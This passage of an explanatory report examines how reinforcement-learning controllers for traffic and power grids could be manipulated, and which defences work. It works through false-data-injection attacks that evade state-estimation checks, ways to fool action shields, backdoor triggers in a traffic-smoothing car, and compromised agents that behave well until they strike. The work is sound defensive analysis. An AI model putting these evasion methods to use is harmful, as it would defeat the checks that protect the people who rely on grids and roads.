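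### Could a manipulated agent start a cascade?

No learned controller is known to have played a part in the 2003 or 2025 blackouts. The relays that spread the first followed fixed settings, and ENTSO-E lists plant rules, protection settings and manual switching as causes of the second. The San Francisco case is less clear because Waymo's cars do rely on artificial intelligence to drive. In a later blog post, Waymo (2026) described a separate safety layer that checks the car's planned path with techniques that include reinforcement learning. But the company attributes the stops to a cautious confirmation rule and too few people to answer requests, not to a bad decision by a learned policy, and there was no attacker either.

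Simulations have only partly connected attacks to cascades. The blackouts in Pan and colleagues' experiments involved overloads, but their simulator handles voltage automatically, so it can't reproduce a surge like Spain's. Veith and colleagues did simulate runaway voltage, but their learned attacker exploited controllers that followed a fixed rule.

The claim that a manipulated agent could cause a cascade on a real grid is therefore an inference. It is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how fast the agent acts. A topology agent that decides every five minutes, as in the L2RPN competitions, would have made about twelve decisions between the first line failure in Ohio and the loss of Sammis-Star. In Spain, only 24 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the separation from France, so the same agent would probably have made none. Manipulating such an agent could leave a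 grid weak or let an overload continue, but the agent would have little influence once the fast part of the cascade had begun. The 2011 cascade that blacked out San Diego falls between these cases. It lasted 11 minutes, and the regional coordinator issued no directives in that time (FERC and NERC, 2012).

Controllers that act within seconds, such as those for voltage or emergency load shedding, matter more during the fast part of a cascade, and humans are least able to correct them.

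One bad decision by an agent usually doesn't spread, because real grids have relays and other protection that don't depend on the agent. Grids regularly lose lines without a blackout. But in the 2003 and 2025 blackouts, the protection itself spread the failure, because each device protected its own equipment and none could respond to conditions across the whole grid.

### One flaw in every car

Failures spread further when many components react in the same way. The Task Force called the zone 2 and zone 3 relays a "common mode of failure" for this reason. A fleet of cars that share one policy has the same weakness, and a group of inverters with identical learned controllers would have it too.

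Suppose each of 100 cars has a 1 per cent chance of stopping at a dark signal. If the cars fail independently, one stops on average, and the chance that ten or more stop together is about one in 13 million. Now suppose the cars share a flaw, and the condition that triggers it occurs 1 per cent of the time and affects all of them at once. One car still stops on average, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 stop. A company that tested its cars one at a time would measure the same failure rate in both cases.

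Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, made a similar point about San Francisco. Stopping and asking for help is sensible for one uncertain car, but, as Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes him, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." Waymo says that it adopted the confirmation rule early in its deployment and that the rule had worked during smaller outages, but the company kept the rule unchanged as its fleet grew.

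A shared policy can fail in some cars and work in others, because each car observes something different. Waymo's cars handled most of the dark signals that day. For many cars to fail together, they also need a common trigger, such as a citywide power cut. An attacker could create one by finding a false message or backdoor trigger that works on one car and reusing it against the others. The cars don't have to influence each other for this to happen, unlike when a compromised agent misleads its teammates.

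Using several different policies would help against accidents, but perhaps less against attacks. An attack designed for one policy can also work on another, as happened with Pan and colleagues' grid agents. Policies trained in the same simulator may also share its errors, even if different companies trained them.

A shared policy is also quicker to repair, because one update can correct a flaw in hundreds of cars at once. Within days of the outage, Waymo was sending all its cars an update with more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. But a faulty or tampered update would reach the cars just as quickly.

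## How exposed are real roads and power grids today?

A learned policy already sets the speed limits on 17 miles of motorway outside Nashville, Tennessee. The same policy runs at 67 sets of signs, so a flaw in it would appear at all of them, as it would in a fleet of identical cars. Few other learned controllers have been deployed on real roads or grids. The agents in the driving and grid experiments described above exist only in simulation, so working out what their failures mean for real equipment takes some care.

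### The speed limits on Interstate 24

Interstate 24 carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go traffic every weekday morning. Gantries about half a mile apart display a speed limit that changes with the traffic, so that drivers slow down before they reach a queue. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 8 March 2024, controllers trained by reinforcement learning replaced the rule-based program that ran these signs. The researchers describe this as the first deployment of its kind on a real road.

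Each gantry has its own agent, which chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour every 30 seconds. It observes five numbers: the average speed and the occupancy (how much of the time vehicles cover the sensor) at its own roadside radar and at the next one upstream, and the limit that the next agent downstream has just chosen. The agents decide in turn, starting with the one furthest downstream, so information about a queue passes upstream from gantry to gantry. The reward penalises a high limit in congested traffic and encourages a gradual reduction ahead of a queue and a high limit when the road is clear.

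Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with eight agents on a simulated seven-mile stretch where only 5 per cent of drivers obeyed the signs, then used copies of it everywhere. After a year, the system had made 70 million decisions and affected 55 million trips, according to CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*.

Official descriptions differ on how independent the system is. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) refers to "recommended actions" that the software sends to the traffic management centre. Zhang and colleagues describe a closed loop in which the centre's own software checks the limits and posts them. The closed loop is more plausible because the system makes a new decision every 30 seconds for each of 67 gantries, or 134 decisions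 a minute, and the people supervising it could not approve each one before it takes effect.

### What the signs are allowed to show

Several fixed rules stand between the neural network and the drivers. The most important one comes from the American manual on traffic signs, which allows a drop of at most 10 miles per hour from one gantry to the next. If $a^i$ is the limit at one gantry and $a^{i-1}$ the limit at the next one downstream, the software removes every option that breaks

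$$a^i\le a^{i-1}+10$$

before the agent chooses. If one sign shows 30, the sign before it can show at most 40, and the ones before that at most 50 and 60.

Another rule replaces the agent's speed limit with one close to the measured traffic speed if the agent picks 30, or picks 70 on a crowded road. A third rule keeps each sign below the legal maximum for its stretch, which operators can lower for roadworks. The last rule removes an isolated high limit between two lower ones, so that drivers don't speed up for half a mile and then brake.

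According to the paper's abstract, the learned policy operates "up to 98%" of the time and the rules override it for the rest. That figure excludes the gantries with a lower legal maximum, where a rule has to correct the policy whenever traffic is light. With all gantries included, the rules left the policy's choice unchanged in 81.3 per cent of decisions westbound and 87.4 per cent eastbound. Even without the lower-maximum gantries, the rules overrode 13.5 per cent of eastbound decisions at peak hours, when the signs matter most.

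The rules limit the damage a bad decision can do, but they don't check whether the radar is right. The speed-matching rule relies on the same measured speed as the policy, so a false measurement would affect both. Under the 10-mile rule, falsely detecting a queue would also keep the next three signs upstream below 70, whatever their own radars measured, though the rule has no effect beyond them. Brief errors matter less because the controllers receive speeds averaged over 90 seconds. A false value in one 30-second report counts for roughly a third of that average. The well-timed single readings that caused crashes in the left-turn experiments would have much less effect here.

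### What the system has achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested the warnings on a four-mile section where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. They calculated what drivers would have encountered on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. When traffic ahead was slower than 30 miles per hour, the last sign before it correctly showed 30 in 88.6 per cent of cases. The older rule-based program, which ran alongside without controlling the signs, would have shown 30 in 74.4 per cent. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6 and 1.7 per cent. The learned policy reacted to unexpected congestion in under a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older program.

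The success rate was even higher, at 98.0 per cent, when the researchers measured it with the same radar data that the policy uses. Averaging the radar speeds hides short slowdowns from both the controller and anyone who checks it with that data. An operator who relied on the same data would overrate the system even without an attack, and might not notice if someone falsified the radar.

The evidence on crashes is weaker. In the year after the signs went live in June 2023, crashes fell 14 per cent, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, at times and places where the signs were showing a reduced limit (or would have been, in the year before). Elsewhere on the same road they rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month. The abstract's figure of 26 per cent seems to come from adding the fall to the rise. Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6 per cent. The learned policy controlled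 the signs for only the last three and a half months of that year, so most of the credit for any improvement belongs to the rule-based program.

Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, studied the signs as a whole without separating the algorithms. They found 13.8 per cent fewer secondary crashes (those that follow from an earlier crash), whereas Zhang and colleagues had found 50 per cent fewer. Gu and Han note that nobody has fully reconciled the state's several crash databases. Estimates of value also differ. Gu and Han put the return on the wider road project at $1.13 per dollar over ten years, while the U.S. Department of Transportation gives a benefit-cost ratio of 4.98 over fifteen years, using a lower discount rate and including large savings from reduced delays.

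None of these evaluations tested the controllers under attack. The likely harm seems modest, though, because the signs don't control the cars. Gu and Han found that drivers in the fast lane often ignored the limits, particularly on the morning commute into Nashville. An attacker who suppressed every correct warning would return the road to roughly its condition before June 2023, except that some drivers may have come to rely on the signs. Needless slowdowns would delay drivers and might cause some rear-end crashes.

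### A hundred cars in real traffic

Researchers had already run a larger experiment on the same motorway in November 2022, when they drove 100 automated vehicles in ordinary traffic over five days to smooth out stop-and-go waves. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, calls it the largest traffic experiment with automated vehicles on an open highway up to then.

Some of the controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, and *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes their development. Others followed explicit equations. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report that a single car running an equation-based controller reduced the speed oscillations in its lane. The success of the test as a whole is therefore weak evidence about learned policies. According to *Traffic Control via Connected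 and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025), some makes of car let the controller request torque or acceleration, while others let it change only the adaptive cruise control setting.

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learned controller they developed for this road. Its inputs are the car's speed, the speed of the car in front, the gap between them, and target speeds based on commercial traffic data, which arrive about three minutes late. The cars don't communicate with each other. In simulation, when the controller drove 4 per cent of vehicles, fuel economy improved by over 15 per cent on stretches with many stop-and-go waves.

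A failsafe overrides the policy and brakes at 3 metres per second squared whenever the gap falls below

$$h^{\min}=6\left[\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)v+1-v_{\text{lead}}\right]$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $v_{\text{lead}}$ the speed of the car in front, both in metres per second. The formula exaggerates the car's own speed slightly, to be safe. At 30 metres per second behind a car at the same speed, it demands a gap of 30 metres.

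The failsafe uses the same three measurements as the backdoored car in the earlier *Stop-and-Go* experiment, so its formula can be applied to both of that car's triggers. The crash trigger was a speed of 4.02 metres per second, with the car in front travelling at 1.99 metres per second and a gap of 2.36 metres. The formula requires a gap of about 21 metres at those speeds, so the failsafe would have braked long before and prevented the crash. The traffic jam trigger was speeds of 3.99 and 3.64 metres per second and a gap of 13.45 metres. The failsafe would not have prevented the jam, because the gap was larger than the 11.3 metres the formula requires and the harmful braking that followed was gentler than the failsafe's limit.

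### Commercial self-driving

Driverless taxis carry passengers every day, and reinforcement learning plays some part in how they drive, though it is hard to establish from outside how large a part. Waymo says its separate safety layer uses reinforcement learning among other techniques. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers Lu, Fu and colleagues reported that a policy trained both to imitate human drivers and to earn a simple reward failed over a third less often in the hardest test scenarios than one trained on imitation alone. Nvidia trained its 2025 driving model, Alpamayo-R1, on recorded driving and then refined it with reinforcement learning.

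These papers describe research models, and a company may use something quite different in its cars. They do suggest that the agents in the attack experiments, which learned purely by trial and error, are poor stand-ins for a commercial system. The left-turn agents had few inputs and little training, whereas a robotaxi uses several kinds of sensor and relies mostly on driving knowledge that comes from people. The agents' collision rates therefore can't be applied to robotaxis. This difference isn't evidence that robotaxis are safe, though, because adversarial inputs also fool networks trained without reinforcement learning, such as image classifiers.

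### Power grids

Grid operators have supported this research from the start without handing over control. Chinese work has come closest to live operation. It began with *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which an agent adjusted the voltage targets of five generators on a small simulated grid with 14 buses. Early in training, the agent could only reduce the number of voltage violations in a test case, but it later learned to clear them all with one action. The next year, Diao, Shi and colleagues described a prototype in the control centre of the Jiangsu provincial grid company in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control*. The prototype exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes. Their evidence comes from calculations of what the agent's actions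 would have done on snapshots of the real grid, not from a record of unsupervised control.

A related project with the grid company in neighbouring Zhejiang dealt with planning. Engineers there spend a lot of time adjusting simulated future scenarios until no line is overloaded. *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a way to automate this. One agent changes the output of power stations over a wide area and, if that isn't enough, other agents move load between local substations. The researchers tested the agents on planning cases the company had used. A manipulated agent could leave engineers with a weak plan, but they would have hours or days to find the mistake.

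European grid operators have mostly aimed to use reinforcement learning agents as advisers to control-room staff. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans, 2020) describes one such agent, developed with the Dutch-German operator TenneT, which suggests switching actions. After training on a single scenario, it kept a simulated 14-bus grid running for a week in 965 of 1,000 other scenarios. This is a good result for such a simple method, but the agent still failed in 35 scenarios, on a grid far smaller than any country's.

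More recent publications also describe obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real grids. Researchers from three grid operators (RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and Germany's 50Hertz) helped write *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark with safety limits and control rules drawn from operators' experience. It states that existing methods struggle with the uncertainty, long time horizons and hard physical limits of real systems. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* identifies the gap between Grid2Op's test cases and real grids as a significant challenge. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning isn't sufficient without some hand-written rules, and note that real transmission networks have thousands of nodes.

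None of this work documents a learned agent that operates switches or power stations on a live transmission grid without human approval. A company could be running one without publishing it, especially for a local task such as voltage control or battery charging. But the blackouts in the L2RPN experiments involved software that no grid operator currently depends on.

### Would an attacker know enough?

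Engineers have reasonable objections to treating those experiments as forecasts. One of the main ones is that many of the most effective attacks need the policy's parameters, which a real attacker would seldom have.

Zhang and colleagues published the algorithm deployed on Interstate 24, together with recorded traffic data and the algorithm's outputs, so that others could study and improve it. Publication lets independent researchers look for flaws, and a public road is a fair subject for public scrutiny. But it also means that secrecy offers no protection in the clearest live case. Even when a policy is secret, attacks developed on a substitute sometimes transfer to it, and attackers can train an adversarial policy if they can run it against the victim agent or a good copy.

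An attacker who knows the policy still needs a way to change what the controller observes, and publishing the code does not provide one. Most of the experiments assume the attacker has this access, and this is probably the stronger part of the objection.

### Would the false readings pass?

A grid operator doesn't feed raw measurements straight into its decisions. Control centres first run state estimation, which finds the state of the grid that best fits all the measurements together and flags those that don't fit. In its simplified linear form, the measurements $z$ depend on the state $x$ through

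$$z=Hx+e$$

where $H$ is a matrix that follows from the grid's layout and the properties of its lines, and $e$ stands for measurement errors. The software calculates the best estimate $\hat{x}$ and then the residual $\|z-H\hat{x}\|$, the overall mismatch between the measurements and the estimate. If the residual exceeds a threshold, at least one measurement must be bad.

Suppose 80 megawatts arrive at a substation on line A and leave on lines B and C, with 50 on B and 30 on C. All three lines have meters. If someone changes the reading for A to 70, the numbers no longer add up. The best estimate spreads the 10-megawatt discrepancy evenly over the three meters, about 3.3 megawatts each. If the meters are normally accurate to within 1 megawatt, the software raises an alarm.

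Now suppose the attacker lowers the readings for A and B by 10 megawatts each. The meters show 70 megawatts flowing in, and 40 and 30 flowing out. The readings still balance, so the operator believes line B carries 40 megawatts when it carries 50.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved the general result in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. If the attacker adds $Hc$ to the measurements, for any vector $c$, the estimate shifts from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x}+c$ and the residual becomes

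$$\|(z+Hc)-H(\hat{x}+c)\|=\|z-H\hat{x}\|$$

which is exactly what it was before. The check can't detect the change, however large it is, because the false measurements describe a grid that could exist.

This answers the objection in principle, but the attack is difficult in practice. The attacker has to know $H$, at least for the relevant part of the grid, and control every meter whose reading must be falsified, since missing even one can make the attack fail. The proof also assumes a linear model, but a real grid is only approximately linear, so large changes may be detectable.

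Most of the attacks on grid agents described earlier don't meet the condition, because they limit how far each reading may move without requiring the readings to agree. In the three-meter example, FGSM would move every reading up or down by the same $\varepsilon$. A would then no longer equal B plus C, since A changes by $\varepsilon$ while B and C together change by 0 or $2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than ordinary meter error, the inconsistency goes unnoticed. If it is larger, state estimation would probably catch the attack as published. An attacker limited to consistent changes would have fewer options and presumably a weaker attack, so the published damage figures are likely too high for a control centre with a working estimator.

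The protection doesn't cover every controller. State estimation usually runs every minute or every few minutes in a central control room, but an inverter that regulates voltage or a device that sheds load in an emergency acts within seconds on its own local measurements, which leaves little time to check them.

### Would something else step in?

Protective relays work independently of a learned agent, so they would usually keep a manipulated agent from burning out a transformer. But protection can also spread a failure, as it did in the 2003 and 2025 blackouts, and an agent may trigger such a failure by pushing the grid towards its limits.

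Human supervision is harder to assess. On Interstate 24, the traffic centre recorded unexpected congestion an average of more than nine minutes after it formed, while the learned policy reacted in under one minute. Each agent makes about sixteen decisions in the eight minutes between. Zhang and colleagues add that some staff have started to treat an unusual drop in the speed limits as a sign of an incident, which they then look for on nearby cameras. The supervisors therefore depend partly on the system they supervise. The cameras are an independent check and would quickly expose an invented queue, but staff would have no reason to look at them if the agents failed to report a real one.

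Human supervision protects well against an agent that misreads good data, but much less against bad data. When an agent only advises a grid control room, a person makes the final decision and can reject a strange suggestion. But the person may be looking at the same false measurements as the agent, in which case the suggestion won't seem strange. Grid operators in Ohio failed to act in 2003 for a similar reason.

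### What intruders have already done

Hackers have broken into both power grid systems and cars. On 23 December 2015, intruders in the computer networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors opened circuit breakers remotely. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, reported that this affected about 225,000 customers. Also in 2015, two security researchers took control of a moving Jeep through its mobile data connection, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States.

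Neither target was a learned agent, but the cases show that outsiders have remotely reached the controls of power grids and cars. The access assumed in the experiments is therefore difficult to get, but possible.

The intruders in Ukraine could open the breakers themselves, so they had no need to trick a program into doing it. That raises the question of why anyone with that much access would bother with the small, carefully calculated changes to an agent's observations studied in this research.

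An attacker might manipulate the learned agent rather than attack the equipment directly for several reasons. Access is often partial, and someone who can alter sensor data may be unable to send commands. A manipulated agent's decision also looks like an ordinary mistake, which may mislead investigators, as when a malicious driver causes a traffic jam that forms far behind them. Where many devices run the same policy, one attack could affect many of them. Some attackers have no inside access and can only act through a car on the same road or a large battery on the same grid. But an intruder who wants a blackout and already controls the breakers doesn't need to manipulate the agent. The agent affects the risk mainly by making partial access more useful to attackers than it used to be.

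### Exposure by application

The table sorts the main applications by how far each has progressed. The last column gives a judgement of how exposed each one is to manipulation today, based on who relies on the controller and what else limits the harm.

| Application | Stage | Exposure today |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits on Interstate 24 | Live and autonomous, with staff watching | Real, but fixed rules and drivers' own eyes limit the harm |
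| Commercial driverless cars | Live and autonomous; share of reinforcement learning mostly undisclosed | Unknown, with the most serious possible consequences |
| Traffic-smoothing cars | Trial on a public road in 2022 | None now; a failsafe would prevent some attacks in a future fleet |
| Voltage control in Jiangsu | Control-room prototype, tested on real grid data | Low on the published evidence |
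| Planning studies in Zhejiang | Tested offline on real planning cases | Low, because engineers have time to check |
| Switching advice for control rooms | Simulation, intended as live advice | None yet; later it will depend on whether staff have independent data |
| Emergency load shedding | Simulation | None yet; potentially high, because nobody could intervene in time |
| Cooperative merging | Simulation | None yet; potentially high, because cars rely on each other's behaviour |

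There is no well-documented example of a power grid using a live reinforcement learning agent to advise its operators, which would be the natural next step. Roads have moved faster, probably because a wrong speed limit does little harm, while a wrong switching action can black out a city. Systems that could do more harm are generally less exposed today, but driverless cars are an exception. They are already on the road, their mistakes can kill, and the public knows less about how they were trained than about the speed-sign system in Tennessee.

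## Which defences work, and at what cost?

Designers can train a learned controller under attack, check its actions, make it depend less on its teammates, prove a limit on what false readings can do to it, or give it backups. Published tests often report large gains, but some of these depend on an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, as in Wan and colleagues' tests on load shedding. A defence may also make the controller slower or more cautious when nobody is attacking. One that protects a single agent may fail once an attacker controls several.

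### Training under attack

Adversarial training exposes an agent to an attacker while it learns. In mathematical terms, the designer tries to solve

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t+\delta_t)$$

The inner minimisation is the attacker's problem described earlier. The outer maximisation is a search for the policy weights $\theta$ that give the agent the highest reward under the worst attack.

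An exact solution is infeasible for realistic tasks, because finding the worst perturbations can take as much computation as training an agent, and they change every time $\theta$ changes. Researchers therefore train the attacker for a while, then the agent, and repeat. This process may never converge. Suppose a car relies mainly on its camera. The attacker learns to falsify the camera input, the car learns to rely on radar instead, the attacker switches to radar, and the car goes back to the camera. The car gets better at resisting the latest attack in each round but ends up no safer.

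The attacker's reward matters too, because an attacker that simply opposes the car's reward may only slow the car down. As in the earlier left-turn attacks, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, reward the attacker only for collisions. Their method, IGCARL, trains a car on the same manoeuvre to maximise its own reward under two constraints:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{adv}(o,\pi(o))\right]\le 0.01,\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\|\pi(o)-\pi(o')\|^2\right]\le 0.01$$

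Here $o$ is the true observation, $o'$ is the altered one, and $Q^{adv}$ is the attacker's estimate of future collisions. The constraint on $Q^{adv}$ discourages risky actions when the car receives $o$, because constant attacks during training could otherwise distort its normal driving. The other constraint keeps the car's action nearly the same whether it receives $o$ or $o'$.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, limits the attacker to five of the 30 steps in each episode. This gives the car more practice at ordinary driving than constant attack would, but fewer examples of attacks to learn from. Attacked steps would make up at most a sixth of a single store, so the paper's method, CARRL, stores attacked and normal steps separately and draws half of each training batch from each store.

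The table shows the percentage of left turns that each car completed without a collision. SAC-Lag is SAC with an added safety constraint, and DARRL is an earlier form of adversarial training.

| Study | Car | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGCARL | SAC | 100 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 | – |
| IGCARL | DARRL | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 | – |
| IGCARL | IGCARL | 100 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 | – |
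| CARRL | SAC-Lag | 96.3 | – | 68.0 | 48.2 | 38.7 |
| CARRL | DARRL | 81.7 | – | 48.2 | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| CARRL | CARRL | 100 | – | 96.3 | 95.6 | 61.3 |

Fan, Wei and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method, IGCARL, has a success rate at least 27.9 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. This is a relative gain, since at $\varepsilon=0.05$ success rose from 68.17 to 87.17 per cent, or 19 percentage points. The claim holds only for the two larger attack budgets. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, IGCARL did slightly worse than DARRL and plain SAC. Without an attack, its cars averaged 12.57 metres per second, about 4 per cent slower than those of the fastest rival method.

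CARRL lowered the collision rate by at least 22.66 percentage points, which its abstract gives as per cent. At $\varepsilon=0.07$, collisions fell from 61.33 to 38.67 per cent of episodes, a relative fall of 37 per cent. The improvement was larger at smaller attack budgets. CARRL reduced performance without an attack more than IGCARL did, as its cars averaged 10.98 metres per second, 15 per cent slower than cars trained with PPO. When Wei and colleagues let the attacker interfere at every step, CARRL had fewer collisions than a version trained under constant attack, but also slightly fewer successes, so more of its cars must have run out of time before getting across.

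IGCARL did better at $\varepsilon=0.05$ than at 0.03, although an attacker with the larger budget can make every change that the smaller one allows. Either the attacker at 0.05 missed some stronger attacks, or the cars tested at the two budgets differed. DARRL completed 98.5 per cent of normal turns in one study and 81.7 per cent in the other, so a gain over "the best rival" depends heavily on how well the rival was trained. CARRL's comparison leaves out IGCARL, so nobody knows which of the two is better.

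Both studies calculated perturbations from the defended car's own policy, so the attacks took the defence into account. But the attackers used in testing had the same goal and design as those used in training, and a different kind of attack might do more damage. Both studies also tested only one car with a learned policy, at a simulated junction.

### Training a voltage controller

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* reports a larger gain. A single agent sets the inverters, capacitors, transformer taps and batteries of a simulated 123-bus network once an hour. It trains for 9,000 simulated days, and after the first 1,000 the training program uses PGD to alter the voltage readings about half the time. The table shows the number of voltages more than 5 per cent from nominal over 50 test days.

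| How the agent trained | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Against FGSM | – | 0 | 257 |
| Against PGD | – | 0 | 0 |

Training the agent against PGD protected it from both PGD and the weaker attack, FGSM, whereas training against FGSM didn't fully protect it from PGD. Training against PGD also didn't seem to hurt performance without an attack, since the average reward rose slightly, from −7.11 to −6.73.

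That last result is a reason for caution. The ordinary agent learned slowly and allowed 650 violations even without an attack, so it was already a poor controller. Some of the improvement may come from more varied training rather than resistance to attack. The test attacks also used the same settings as the training attacks and changed only the voltage readings. The defended agent may have learned to rely more on its other inputs, such as battery charge and its own previous settings. An attacker who knew this could falsify the battery readings instead.

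Adversarial training has also worked for teams of agents in StarCraft, using Lee and colleagues' WALL method, and against opponents that cut power lines, in Pan and colleagues' experiments. In both cases, the evidence is strongest for attacks that resemble those used in training.

### Checking each action

An action filter, or shield, checks each action the policy proposes and blocks any that would break a limit, but it doesn't improve the policy itself. In Malik's controller for power grids, a learned policy proposes a switching action, a simulator predicts the load on every line one step later, and the shield blocks the action if any predicted load exceeds the limit.

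Malik tested this on the 14-substation grid by forcing a line out of service at the start of each run, which lasted at most 200 steps. The full system adds a two-level design in which the policy chooses among broad switching goals.

| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak load (limit = 1) | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
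| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the survival time, but the average peak of 1.14 means that lines still exceeded their limits. A filter of this kind can't guarantee Malik's hard limit on line loads. Losing a line may cause an overload before the controller acts, and blocking a bad action doesn't remove an overload that already exists. According to the appendix, the shield replaces a blocked action with doing nothing, which may be the worst choice at such a moment. (The main text describes a search for the nearest safe action instead.)

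The shield did not measurably harm performance in normal operation on the small grid, where the shielded policy survived longer than the plain one. On a larger grid, both policies survived all 200 steps, so there were no failures for the shield to prevent. These figures need confirmation because the paper is unfinished and still contains an instruction to insert the charts.

Malik tested the shield against line outages but not false readings, which could mislead it because its predictions start from the observed state of the grid. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts carries 95, but an attacker has lowered the reading to 85. If the policy proposes an action that adds 10 megawatts, the shield predicts a load of 95 and allows the action, and the line then carries 105.

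An attacker could also use the shield to stop the controller from acting. If the attacker changes the reading from 95 to 105, and the policy proposes moving 4 megawatts to another line, the shield predicts 101 and blocks a helpful action. Fan, Wei and colleagues point out that safety checkers for cars usually assume clean readings too. Building safety into training doesn't solve this problem, as the left-turn attacks on FNI-RL cars described earlier showed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that shared safety limits may even help an attacker.

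If engineers know that a reading can't be wrong by more than 5 megawatts, they can set the filter on a 100-megawatt line to block anything above 95. This restores the protection, but it always leaves 5 per cent of the line's capacity unused and still fails if the error is 10 megawatts. Giving the filter separate measurements would help more, but a filter that checks one agent at a time can still approve two actions that are dangerous only in combination, such as two cars each drifting 4 metres towards the other.

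### Distrusting teammates

Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may misbehave in any way, including by appearing to work normally. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study a team in which an unknown group of agents is Byzantine. A central policy sets a planned action for every agent. The compromised agents see the plan and may secretly do something else. The learning algorithm observes the plan, the reward and the next state, but not which agents disobeyed or what they did.

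Screening messages doesn't help here because the harm comes from the compromised agents' actions. Sun and Wang's algorithm searches for the plan with the highest reward under the worst behaviour those agents are capable of, without trying to identify which agents are compromised.

This works only if the compromised agents show what they can do. Suppose a healthy car can pass a compromised one on the left or the right. The compromised car could force a crash on only one side, and nobody knows which. If it behaves well for 1,000 trips, both sides look equally safe. A team that picks a side at random each time will have passed on the dangerous side about 500 times, and every other rule does at least that badly in one of the two possible cases. Sun and Wang prove in a similar setting that no algorithm can avoid this by studying the public record. A period of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence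 that a teammate is safe.

Their guarantee includes this limitation. Over $K$ episodes, the expected total shortfall from the best achievable worst-case reward is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(H^2S\sqrt{AK}\right)+\mathbb{E}[D_K]$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithms. $D_K$ measures how much more harm the compromised agents could have done than they actually did. If they always do their worst, $D_K$ is zero, and the average shortfall per episode roughly halves each time the number of episodes quadruples.

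With ten steps, ten states and two cars with five actions each, Sun and Wang's full formula, including its constants, drops below the largest possible loss only after more than 500 billion episodes. The algorithm also relies on a planning step that nobody has shown how to carry out efficiently. The result is valuable as theory because it covers any fixed group of compromised agents, but it isn't yet a usable defence.

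The paper finds that the team can gain by choosing at random if the compromised agents act without seeing the plan. For example, an attacker who can block one of two lanes will always stop a car whose choice it knows in advance, but will stop a car that chooses at random only half the time. Keeping plans private until the last moment could therefore help, although it also makes cooperation harder.

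Other defences check for suspicious data. A method by Isozaki and colleagues, described in the voltage-control paper, detects false voltage readings by checking whether they are consistent across places and times. Gao and colleagues' message filter for cars worked similarly. Such checks can catch false reports, but not an agent that sends accurate reports and then acts badly.

### Cars that stay robust as a team

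*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Aouf, 2025) tests a defence on cars that learn to drive together. Three cars with the same policy cross a T-junction in the CARLA simulator. Each combines its own camera image with information from the other cars' images, so one altered image can mislead all three.

R-CCMARL trains the cars on images altered to increase the predicted risk of a collision. Separate networks estimate future reward and future risk, so that a high reward for speed can't hide a high risk. Training also penalises any difference between the actions a car would choose with and without the attack. The table shows the percentage of 50 runs in which cars 1, 2 and 3 reached their destinations. MAPPO is a standard method for training teams of agents.

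| Method | Only car 2 attacked | All three attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 80, 0, 40 | 40, 0, 0 |
| Risk estimate only | 84, 24, 78 | 78, 8, 70 |
| R-CCMARL | 98, 82, 90 | 90, 78, 84 |

This is the most direct evidence that a jointly trained team of cars can withstand attacks on several members. Risk estimation alone helped cars 1 and 3 but barely protected car 2, so training under attack seems to matter most.

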